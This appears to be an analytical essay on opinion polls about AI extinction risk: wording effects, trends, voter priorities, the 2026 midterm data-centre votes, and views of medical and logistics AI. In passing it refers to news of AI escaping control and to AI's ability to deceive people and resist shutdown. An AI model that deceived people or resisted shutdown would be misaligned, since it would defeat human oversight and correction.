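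The London polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate. These add up to the 63% in the headlines, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Another 15% saw a very small risk and 7% none, according to 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*. The remaining 15% or so chose none of these answers.

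The headline figure depends heavily on the word "moderate". Without that answer, it falls to 37%. Nobody told respondents what probability "moderate" meant, so people who put the risk at 2% and at 30% could both reasonably have chosen it. The 17% who chose "almost certain" are more surprising. Read literally, their answer means they expect AI to destroy humanity, a more extreme position than most campaigners hold. Some of them no doubt meant only that they were very worried.

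On 30 September the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. The 73% is the highest of the autumn figures, and it comes from the question with the most permissive wording. "Could" and "potentially" both make it easier to express concern, and a threat to survival may never be carried out. The question also measured how concerned people were, not how likely they thought the threat was.

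CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This worry is about loss of control, but such harm could be far less severe than extinction, so the result is little evidence of how many Americans worry about extinction.

Asking whether extinction is likely produces much lower figures. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The Argument, an American magazine, ran the survey between 29 May and 3 June, before the summer's events, so opinion may have changed a little by September. The difference in wording could account for most of the gap, because someone who sees a moderate risk can consistently say that extinction is unlikely.

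In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles. That is nearly twice the 27% in a poll that asked registered voters almost the same question. Respondents may also have taken "destroy humanity" to include something short of extinction, such as a ruined civilisation. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap, which is a good reason not to rely on any single poll.

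### What changes in wording do

In its first poll in April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The question followed one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that quoted an open letter on "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics thought these earlier questions had primed people to worry, and YouGov tried to find out that year how much its questions were shaping the answers.

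In its second poll, which asked about nine causes of extinction, YouGov dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the question about the letter to the end. It asked first about the end of humanity in general, and it let people say that AI could not possibly cause it, which 10% did. Again, 46% were concerned.

This is reassuring about the earlier questions, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. YouGov changed several things at once, and some of the changes could have cancelled each other out. Spending several minutes thinking about the end of humanity might prime people as strongly as an open letter does. Both polls also measured how concerned people were about a "possibility", which is the part of the wording most likely to inflate the answer.

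YouGov ran a randomised test on a related question, whether people supported a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% among respondents who saw no arguments, 61% among those who saw the letter's warning, and 60% among those who saw both the warning and a reply from its critics. About 330 people saw each version of the question, so differences of 3 or 4 points could be due to chance.

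The form of the answer affects the results much more than the preamble does. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed Americans in April 2023 and estimated that 66% thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June it asked 2,407 adults for a percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and weighted the answers to match the population. The median was 15%, but the average was 26% because a minority gave very large numbers. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% or so of people would have chosen exactly zero.

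If two-thirds of the public think an outcome is not at all likely, half of the public cannot also give it a chance of 15% or more. Different people took part in the two surveys, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction between them, so opinion might have shifted. But both surveys also asked how much people worried about AI in their daily lives, and those answers hardly changed. In June, 68% still worried "only a little bit" or less. Most people probably have no settled probability in mind and make one up when a survey asks for it. Rethink Priorities warned that giving a percentage does not show that a respondent understands what it implies.

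The difference between the public's answers in the two surveys weakens any comparison with experts. The public's median of 15% was above the 5–10% that Rethink Priorities gave as typical of AI researchers, which would mean the public overestimated the risk. The "not at all likely" answers from two months earlier would mean the public underestimated it.

Answers also depend on the time frame. In YouGov's second poll, 51% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end, from any cause, within a thousand years, but only 18% thought so within ten. Most of the questions from autumn 2026 gave no date, so each person could choose their own time frame.

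### Has belief risen?

Because the questions differ so much, only repeated ones can show a change. These include the Observatory's open question and YouGov's question about the end of the human race on Earth, which YouGov has asked repeatedly since 2023. After the two polls in April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked it of 1,989 adults that November. MarketingProfs, a publisher for marketing professionals, reported the result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reported two more.

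| Date | Named AI among three causes of extinction | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | |
| April 2023 | 12% | 46% |
| November 2023 | | 43% |
| April 2024 | 15% | |
| November–December 2024 | | 36% |
| March 2025 | | 37% |
| June 2025 | | 43% |
| December 2025 | 24% | |
| August 2026 | 34% | |

Unprompted awareness rose, while prompted concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024 and then regained most of the loss by June 2025. Gallup (2026) found a similar dip in a broader attitude. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

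According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this risk in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. If liberals make up between a quarter and a third of adults, their increase alone would add about 5 or 6 points to the national total. The share of adults who say they are concerned when asked is therefore probably higher than in 2023, almost entirely because of liberals.

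The Politico poll shows a milder version of this split, with 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters seeing at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. According to the breakdown in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% of each group thought destruction almost certain, but 26% of Harris voters called the risk significant, compared with 17% of Trump voters. Trump had publicly dismissed the warnings, which may have contributed to the difference.

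Answers to other repeated questions have changed little. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in autumn 2026, 62% of voters saw AI as a danger to humanity, about the same as in August 2025. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, although the break-ins and most of the warnings had come since then.

Unprompted awareness had more room to grow, since it started at 7%. It can also rise without people becoming more convinced, because someone who has recently heard several news stories about AI escaping control will think of AI sooner when asked about extinction. Much of the rise may come from people who would have agreed with the idea in 2023 if asked about it.

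The Observatory's author favours the summer's events and faster progress in AI as explanations for the latest jump. The timing fits the summer's events only loosely, because the August survey came after the first disclosures about break-ins but before the September resignations and warnings. The previous survey was in December, so awareness may have risen during the spring. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked growing worry to the September warnings, which is a closer match in time, but the worry was about AI's impact in general.

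### Outside the United States

Public First put the same questions to people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain in September 2026, with more than 2,000 respondents in each country. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* puts Britain, Canada and France close to the American total of nearly two-thirds, so Germany and Spain were less worried. The share who saw a very low risk or none ranged from 22% to 33%. Across the five countries and the United States, an average of 12% thought destruction almost certain, compared with 17% of Americans.

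Britain shows the same gap between prompted and unprompted answers as the United States. When YouGov asked 1,287 UK adults directly, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. This is more than four times the share who had picked AI from a list of causes of extinction in 2023. The surveys were done at different times, but no plausible change in opinion would explain a gap that large.

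Evidence from the rest of the EU is thinner. France, Germany and Spain are large, but they are three of the 27 member states, and all are in the west.

There is even less evidence for China and India. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, found that people there are often more positive and optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain. This doesn't show that they worry less about extinction, because people can be optimistic about a technology and still fear it. In the Yahoo News survey, most Americans thought AI likely to destroy humanity, yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Any claim about what "the public" believes therefore applies only to a few rich Western countries and leaves out China and India, which together have about a third of the world's people.

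### A mechanism or a film plot?

Someone who has seen *The Terminator* can tell a pollster that AI might destroy humanity without knowing any of the reasoning behind the claim. That person would count as aware on the Observatory's open question by writing "robots".

The Future of Life Institute (2025) tested American adults on what AI can do. Just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive people, and fewer correctly judged its ability to resist being shut down. The last step of the usual argument depends on these two abilities. The same month, 63% of the adults in the Yahoo News survey thought AI was at least somewhat likely to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. Many people evidently accept the conclusion without knowing how it is supposed to happen.

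One would expect that whether they got the idea from films or took someone's word for it, as most people do with climate science. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, while 26% took the warnings for marketing. It is reasonable to believe an informed person's warning, though the belief is then only as reliable as that person.

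Films also don't explain the timing. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, and thirty-two years later only 5% of Britons chose AI as a likely cause of extinction. The number jumped after ChatGPT gave people a general system to use. Greater familiarity also goes with greater concern in the American surveys. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents, according to MarketingProfs. But this knowledge was self-reported, and frequent users may simply be younger. In April 2023, adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those aged 65 or over.

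Many of those who fear for humanity may be thinking of people misusing AI rather than AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival, but that figure does not show how many fear losing control of AI. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing it. People in Britain also bring up misuse when they can talk freely. In 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask UK residents about AI, and 32% raised misuse and online harms, a category that includes fraud, scams and deepfakes. These answers do not mean the public is wrong, because a person directing an AI system against everyone else is one of the recognised routes to existential catastrophe.

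## How high people rank the risk among their concerns

In The Argument's poll, 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two.

Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how high people rank it among the issues they care about. It matters because politicians have little to fear at the next election if they neglect a danger that voters believe in but rank low. In the April 2026 edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior congressional staff, 6% of respondents expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues in November's midterm elections, while 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be.

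In The Argument's figures, voters who expected AI to end humanity were barely more likely, if at all, than other voters to treat it as a top issue. Extinction seemed likely to 27% of voters, and 25% thought so without ranking AI highly. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Another 4% ranked AI highly without thinking extinction likely, which is between 5% and 6% of the remaining 73%. Given rounding, the two rates could easily be equal.

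### Rankings and ratings

How high AI ranks among public concerns depends heavily on whether a pollster makes people choose between issues. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026) asked half its sample which one issue they would most like congressional candidates to talk about, without offering a list. Two percent named technology or AI. The other half chose from a list that left out AI. Healthcare got 4% without the list and 19% with it, so listing AI would probably have raised its share too.

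Rating questions, which let people call as many issues important as they like, give far higher numbers. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, including 54% of Democratic voters and 34% of Republican voters. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, just ahead of the environment and climate policy at 41%. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a similar result from an October poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC), which found AI well behind healthcare and the war with Iran.

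Other polls ask only about the single biggest problem. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series records what Americans name unprompted, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an NBC News poll on the most important issue facing the country.

| Poll (2026) | What people had to say about the issue | AI | The economy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | One of their two top issues | 6% | | Jain |
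| Pew, July | The one issue candidates should discuss (no list) | 2% (technology and AI) | 27% | Pew Research Center |
| Gallup, September | The country's most important problem (no list) | 1% (computers and technology) | 31% | Gallup |
| NBC News, October | The country's most important issue | 3% (AI data centres) | | Reason |
| Pew, October | Very important to their vote | 44% | 84% | Pew Research Center |
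| AP-NORC, October | Among the most important issues in their vote | 35% | 85% | EconoTimes |

None of these questions was about extinction. A voter who called AI very important might have been thinking of a job, a child's homework or an electricity bill, so even these low figures are an upper limit on the priority people give to existential risk.

### Why people who expect extinction rank it low

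Someone who expects AI to kill everyone but votes based on the price of groceries seems to be making a mistake. There are at least four explanations for this behavior, and they have very different implications for the complaint that people underweight the risk.

In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll of 2,444 American adults, those who thought extinction from AI within 50 years more likely also worried more about AI in daily life and were more likely to support a pause in AI research. Rethink Priorities was concerned about "pseudo-opinions", which people form on the spot because a survey has asked for one. But if answers about extinction were pure noise, they would be unrelated to other answers, so these correlations are decent evidence that the answers mean something. They don't prove that people literally expect extinction, because anyone who simply dislikes AI might agree with every bad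 prediction about it.

Rethink Priorities also tried to find out whether people were hiding their views or exaggerating them. It asked respondents to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction by AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. People sometimes reveal an embarrassing opinion by attributing it to others, so the gap might mean that some respondents were playing down their fears, or they might have misjudged what other Americans think. A better test would be to ask the same people again a month later, since those with a real belief should give much the same answer.

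Feeling powerless may also affect how high people rank the risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press report on an AP-NORC poll, quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota. Theusch brought up *The Terminator* and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

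Voters may also see no way to influence AI with their vote. About four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. AI therefore gave well over half the public no reason to prefer one party, so people could care about it a great deal and still leave it off a list of voting issues. But about eight in ten also called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, which suggests they think the government can do something about it. Pollsters could ask people who expect extinction whether the government can make it less likely, then check whether those who say yes rank AI higher.

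Distance in time probably explains part of the gap. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that 22% of Americans thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, but only 9% within ten. So more than half of those who saw a real chance of it did not expect it soon. These figures are old, and prominent people have since warned of disaster within a decade. A poll could test this explanation by giving different people different dates for the possible disaster and then asking each for their top issues.

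Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's results together, favour a related explanation, which is that the danger remains theoretical until voters see AI affecting their own lives. They note that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compares this with abortion. Polls showed that overturning Roe v. Wade would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. The comparison is more helpful for job losses than for extinction, because voters could not punish anyone after an extinction, so a smaller disaster would have to persuade them beforehand. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will change voters' minds.

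The simplest explanation is that other problems are more pressing. Many voters cannot comfortably pay for petrol or healthcare this month, and those concerns can fill both places when a survey asks for their top two issues. The gap between Pew's 44% and The Argument's 6% suggests that many people care about AI but care more about other things. This explanation is incomplete, however, because extinction matters more than the price of petrol if it is likely, close and preventable. A voter who ranks it lower must doubt at least one of those things or not have thought about it much.

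Few people would dismiss concern about climate change as a pseudo-opinion, yet climate change also got 1% in Gallup's September survey of the most important problem. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led Gallup's separate pre-election poll. Climate change came last of the 11 topics in that poll, with 29% calling it extremely important to their vote, compared with 50% for the economy, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. We should therefore expect a large, slow danger to rank low even when people believe in it, so AI's low rank is poor evidence that their concern about AI is insincere. Distance and more urgent problems together explain the pattern best, but no poll has tested the explanations against one another.

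### Extinction compared with jobs, misuse and the environment

People rank losing control of AI about as high as losing jobs when a poll lets them choose both. In the AP-NORC poll, Americans were about as likely to want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control as protecting workers. Smaller majorities rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy as highly important. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

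People can want AI "under human control" for many reasons besides survival, though, such as a chatbot giving a teenager bad advice. And when voters were asked which worried them more, they leaned towards economic disruption over AI falling out of human control, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*. Misuse also worried more people than loss of control did in the Quinnipiac University poll.

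More Americans also expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 71% of adults expect this over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 61% to 73%. These are predictions rather than rankings of concern, but the share of adults who expect fewer jobs is nearly three times the share who told The Argument that they expected extinction.

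Concern about AI's environmental impact has risen faster. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, report that 53% of Americans are extremely or very concerned about it, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats account for much of the increase. When people describe their worries in their own words, recurring themes include deepfakes, disinformation and the decline of human skills, according to Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*.

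Everyday harms also seem to worry people more than extinction does. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, the belief that AI would do more harm than good was more closely associated with daily worry than the belief that it would cause extinction. Rethink Priorities suggested that people can more easily picture losing a job, and that they may dwell on it more because they can prepare for it. Another explanation it noted is that a question about overall harm covers every complaint about AI, so it should predict worry better than a question about any single outcome.

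AI has also ranked low among causes of extinction. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in the same poll to pick the most likely cause, an estimated 4% chose AI. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change, and asteroids and pandemics also ranked above AI. Unprompted awareness of the risk has nearly tripled since then, so the 4% figure is now mainly useful as a record of past opinion.

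### The midterms and the effect of the summer

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 made AI a prominent political subject, mostly through data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models. Voters decided 41 local measures, most of which would ban or restrict data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 40 of the 41 passed, while Reason counts 39. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that included hard-line positions on data centres.

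More than half of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, Reason reports. Voters could name as many major factors as they liked, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 3% who called data centres the country's most important issue in the NBC poll a few weeks earlier. About nine in ten voters named government corruption as a major factor, and about the same share named the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). When voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

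It is harder to say whether data centres changed many votes. In August, survey researchers polled 1,000 adults and reported in Talking Points Memo that opponents of data centres preferred Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives by 48% to 25%. Some of that preference remained after they controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, perhaps because Republicans had also turned against data centres, leaving little to argue about.

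Very little of the opposition to data centres seems to come from fear of extinction. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters opposed data centres in their own communities, and the August survey asked people to explain why in their own words. Environmental reasons, such as the strain on water supplies, were given by 28%, while 15% mentioned noise and other quality-of-life problems, and 10% mentioned utility bills. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Some of that group may well fear a superintelligence, but one quoted in the article wanted AI "proven safe" before large-scale use, which could refer to almost any kind of harm. Campaigners therefore claim too much if they treat the ballot results as a vote on existential risk.

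Gallup's series is the best available check on whether AI became more prominent among people's concerns after the summer's break-ins and warnings. The share of respondents naming "Advancement of computers/technology" was below 0.5% from May to July and 1% in August and September. That is a difference of only a few people in an ordinary national sample, and the share had already reached 1% in April. Gallup has no separate category for AI, so it may count someone who fears being replaced by a chatbot under unemployment. A large rise should still have shown up, though the September survey may have come too early to show the full effect of that month's resignations and warnings.

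October's higher figures from Pew and AP-NORC cannot show whether priority has risen since the spring, because they come from rating questions and have no matching spring figures. Repeating The Argument's two questions would be more informative. For now, the evidence suggests awareness has risen much faster than priority. Unprompted awareness of AI as a possible cause of extinction rose by ten points between December 2025 and August 2026, while the share of Americans who named technology as the country's main problem stayed at about 1%.

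### Support for action and willingness to pay for it

Support for restricting AI is broad, even though the issue ranks low among people's concerns. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that 51% of Americans supported a pause on some AI research, 25% opposed it, and 70% favoured a federal regulator like the one that approves medicines. In autumn 2026, AP-NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. In that survey, 58% opposed companies building such systems, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over them.

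People can support a pause without saying what they would give up for it. Quinnipiac University came closest to testing this in September 2026, when it asked 1,202 adults about independent safety standards for AI. EconoTimes reports that 86% supported the standards even if they slowed development.

A large majority of adults, 86%, accept a slowdown, but slower development is a sacrifice only for people who want AI to advance quickly. Since 64% already think AI is moving too fast, at least 50% must hold both views, if the two polls describe the same public. Those people want slower development anyway. At most 36% accepted a slowdown without already thinking that AI was moving too fast. Most people similarly give up little by voting against a local data centre, and they may expect the vote to spare them noise and higher bills.

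Answers about expensive policies are unreliable even when support is high. The Argument found that voters would back a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, if AI caused some of the widespread problems people fear. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, pointed out that respondents had not thought through what these policies would involve, since paying each person $50,000 is a very different policy from paying $15,000.

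A proper test of public support for AI safety would name a sacrifice, such as higher taxes, more expensive software or a year's delay to a new cancer drug, and vary its size to see when support drops sharply. Without such a test, polls show that Americans want AI to be safer but not how much they would give up for it, which is what the standard of democratic preference requires. Even asking whether they would pay $5 a year, the sum in Shulman and Thornley's example, would reveal more than asking whether someone else's company should slow down.

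## Attitudes to AI in medicine, logistics and climate work

Most Americans don't know much about the specialised AI systems around them, which is evidence against the complaint's other claim, that narrow AI absorbs the attention general AI ought to get. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults whether, to the best of their knowledge, a doctor or other healthcare provider had ever used AI in their care. In *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) report that 16% said yes, 37% said no and 46% were not sure. Fewer than a quarter of those who said yes thought they understood very well how their provider had used it.

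### Results that explain the interest

Hospitals, delivery companies and forecasters give narrow AI much more attention than the public does, with good reason. Some of the best evidence for AI in medicine comes from breast screening in Sweden, where researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. In the other, an AI system sorted the scans by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists find cancers.

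*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), published in *The Lancet*, reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer received a negative result. The trial mainly compared rates of interval cancer, meaning cancer that screening misses and that is found before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88. Chance could explain that difference, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18. But the researchers aimed to show only that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and 1.18 is just inside that limit. The radiologists also had less reading to do with AI.

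Few medical AI products have evidence this good. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,614 AI devices by September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). About three-quarters of the devices listed in late 2025 were for radiology. Most AI devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. In an analysis cited by Stanford HAI of devices authorised up to the end of 2024, only 2.4% of those with clinical studies had data from a randomised trial. Hospitals' own figures can still be impressive, such as the 17% relative fall in sepsis deaths that UC San Diego Health reported with an alarm called COMPOSER.

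In logistics, UPS credits its route planner, ORION, with saving about 100 million miles of driving a year. In weather forecasting, Google DeepMind found in 2023 that its GraphCast model was more accurate than the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures, such as temperature or wind speed at a given height and number of days ahead. GraphCast also produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single machine. Better forecasts help people prepare for storms and heatwaves but don't cut emissions, so they are only part of what people mean by AI for the climate.

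### What the public and experts expect

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares Pew surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts from the second half of 2024. The experts were US-based authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. The figures for the environment come from Stanford HAI's chart of the same surveys.

| View | US public | AI experts |
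|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for medical care over the next 20 years | 44% | 84% |
| AI will be good for the environment over the next 20 years | 20% | 36% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs for truck drivers over the next 20 years | 33% | 62% |
| AI today would do better than professional drivers at driving people around | 19% | 51% |

Of the ten areas Pew asked about, people were most hopeful about AI's effect on medical care, ahead of education, jobs and the economy. Still, only 44% of adults expected a good effect there. The other 56% included people who expected equally good and bad effects or were not sure, but a 44% share does not suggest a public captivated by medical AI.

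The experts' figures represent only the people who replied, most of whom were men. Among the men, 43% expected AI to be good for the environment and 89% expected it to be good for medical care, compared with 18% and 72% of the women. These percentages imply that roughly 70% of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the expert figure would be about 31% for the environment and 81% for medical care. The gap between experts and the public would shrink from 16 points to about 11 on the environment, but would still be very wide on medicine. AI experts also have careers in the field, which gives them better information about it and a reason to think well of it.

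### Uses that people welcome

Americans are most open to AI doing jobs that involve a lot of data and little personal judgement. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked 5,023 adults in June 2025 how big a role AI should play in ten areas. The share who wanted it to have at least a small role was highest for weather forecasting, at 74%, and was 66% for developing new medicines. At the other extreme, 73% wanted AI to have no role in advising people about their faith in God.

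Support is broad but not very strong. Only 35% wanted AI to play a big role in weather forecasting, although forecasters already rely on computers for almost everything. Support also varies widely with education. Among people with postgraduate degrees, 88% wanted at least a small role for AI in forecasting and 85% in developing medicines, compared with 62% and 52% of people with no education beyond high school.

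Few people bring up such uses themselves, although far more agree when a pollster names the idea, as with extinction. Pew asked the quarter of surveyed adults who rated AI's benefits to society as high to give their main reason in their own words. The most common answer, given by 41%, was greater efficiency. Another 23%, or about 6% of all adults, mentioned an expansion of human or technological abilities, a category that includes faster scientific and medical progress.

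People become more cautious when AI comes closer to their own treatment. Yam and colleagues found that 81% wanted their provider to tell them if AI analysed their scans, and 56% wanted to know even if it only scheduled their appointments. Just over half thought they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say.

The medical AI that people knowingly use is often general rather than narrow. According to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a quarter of Americans use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and similar shares use them to understand lab results or learn more about a doctor's diagnosis. Nearly all of these users find the information helpful. None of the 1,614 devices on the FDA's list uses generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, but that may change soon. In March the agency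 gave "breakthrough" status to RecovryAI's generative AI application for patients, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

Opinion polls about "AI in medicine" are hard to use as evidence for the complaint, because a patient who praises medical AI may be thinking of ChatGPT and be unaware of the narrow system that helped to read their mammogram.

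### Trucks, warehouses and jobs

Pollsters and academics have asked much less about logistics. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Of these, 26 were about healthcare and 10 about self-driving vehicles, but the review's list of topics has no category for logistics or climate. Pew's two surveys did not cover parcel routing or warehouse robots either. Their closest question was the one about truck drivers' jobs.

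Americans are generally more pessimistic than experts about jobs, with 64% expecting AI to reduce the total number over 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. But experts were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect fewer truck drivers, and a fifth of the public was unsure. The two groups agreed about cashiers, with 73% of each expecting fewer. The public may have judged the two jobs differently simply because most shoppers have used a self-checkout till, whereas few people have seen a driverless truck.

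The public was also sceptical of AI's ability to drive. The question was about carrying passengers, not freight. The answers date from 2024, and wider use of driverless taxis could have changed some minds since. Still, people who were very interested in automated transport would probably have been less sceptical.

People who think about automation in logistics may do so because they worry about their jobs. A Minnesota truck driver, for example, told the Associated Press that self-driving trucks were his main concern. McClain and colleagues found that 56% of adults were extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs, compared with 25% of experts. In the studies Biały and colleagues reviewed, people tended to support AI that seemed to help a person do a job, such as diagnosing a disease, and to be more doubtful when it seemed to replace human judgement. This suggests that people would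 view route planning software such as ORION, which helps drivers, more favourably than self-driving trucks, which replace them, but the studies of trucks and jobs do not compare the two.

### AI for the climate and AI's own footprint

Pew's question about the environment combines AI's uses in environmental work with its own consumption of resources. Someone who expects AI to be bad for the environment might doubt that it can help design better batteries, or might be thinking of the electricity and water that data centres use. The findings that 20% expected a good effect and 74% wanted AI in weather forecasting are consistent, because a person can welcome better forecasts and still think that AI does the environment more harm than good.

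Concern about AI's environmental footprint is much easier to find than enthusiasm for its use in climate work. In a 2025 poll, 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, according to *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, published by EPIC, an energy research institute at the University of Chicago. EPIC also found that about a third expected AI to hurt the environment more than help it. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans by 13 percentage points, a smaller gap than for any other industry in the poll.

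Data centres get even worse ratings. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* reports that in January 2026, 39% of 8,512 adults thought them mostly bad for the environment and 4% thought them mostly good. A quarter had never heard of data centres, and more than half of the rest thought them mostly bad for the environment. Views of their economic effects were more favourable, with 25% calling them mostly good for local jobs and 15% mostly bad.

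People who had heard more about data centres disliked them more. Among those who had heard a lot, 63% thought data centres were bad for the environment, compared with 48% of those who had heard a little. The gap was wider on home energy costs, at 67% against 42%. Learning about data centres may turn people against them, but people who already dislike them or have one planned nearby also have more reason to read about them.

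Most of this worry is about general AI, though not about extinction. The new data centres exist largely to train and run large models, and a weather model that needs one machine for a minute adds very little to the demand. In climate work, then, the public mildly approves of the specialised tools but feels more strongly about a present harm from general systems.

### Calmer or more worried?

In surveys that covered both narrow uses of AI and its dangers, many respondents approved of the uses and feared the dangers. A woman whose cancer an AI system helped to find might come to trust AI in general, or she might realise how capable it has become and start to worry, but so far there is no good evidence for either effect.

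In the survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 74% wanted AI to have some role in weather forecasting and 57% rated AI's risks to society as high. Those shares add up to 131%, so at least 31% of adults must have given both answers. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 44% expected AI to be good for medical care but only 17% expected it to be good for the country, so at least 27% were hopeful about medicine without being hopeful about AI's overall effect. General attitudes have not improved since. In February 2026, 40% of adults expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative and 16% expected it to be positive, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

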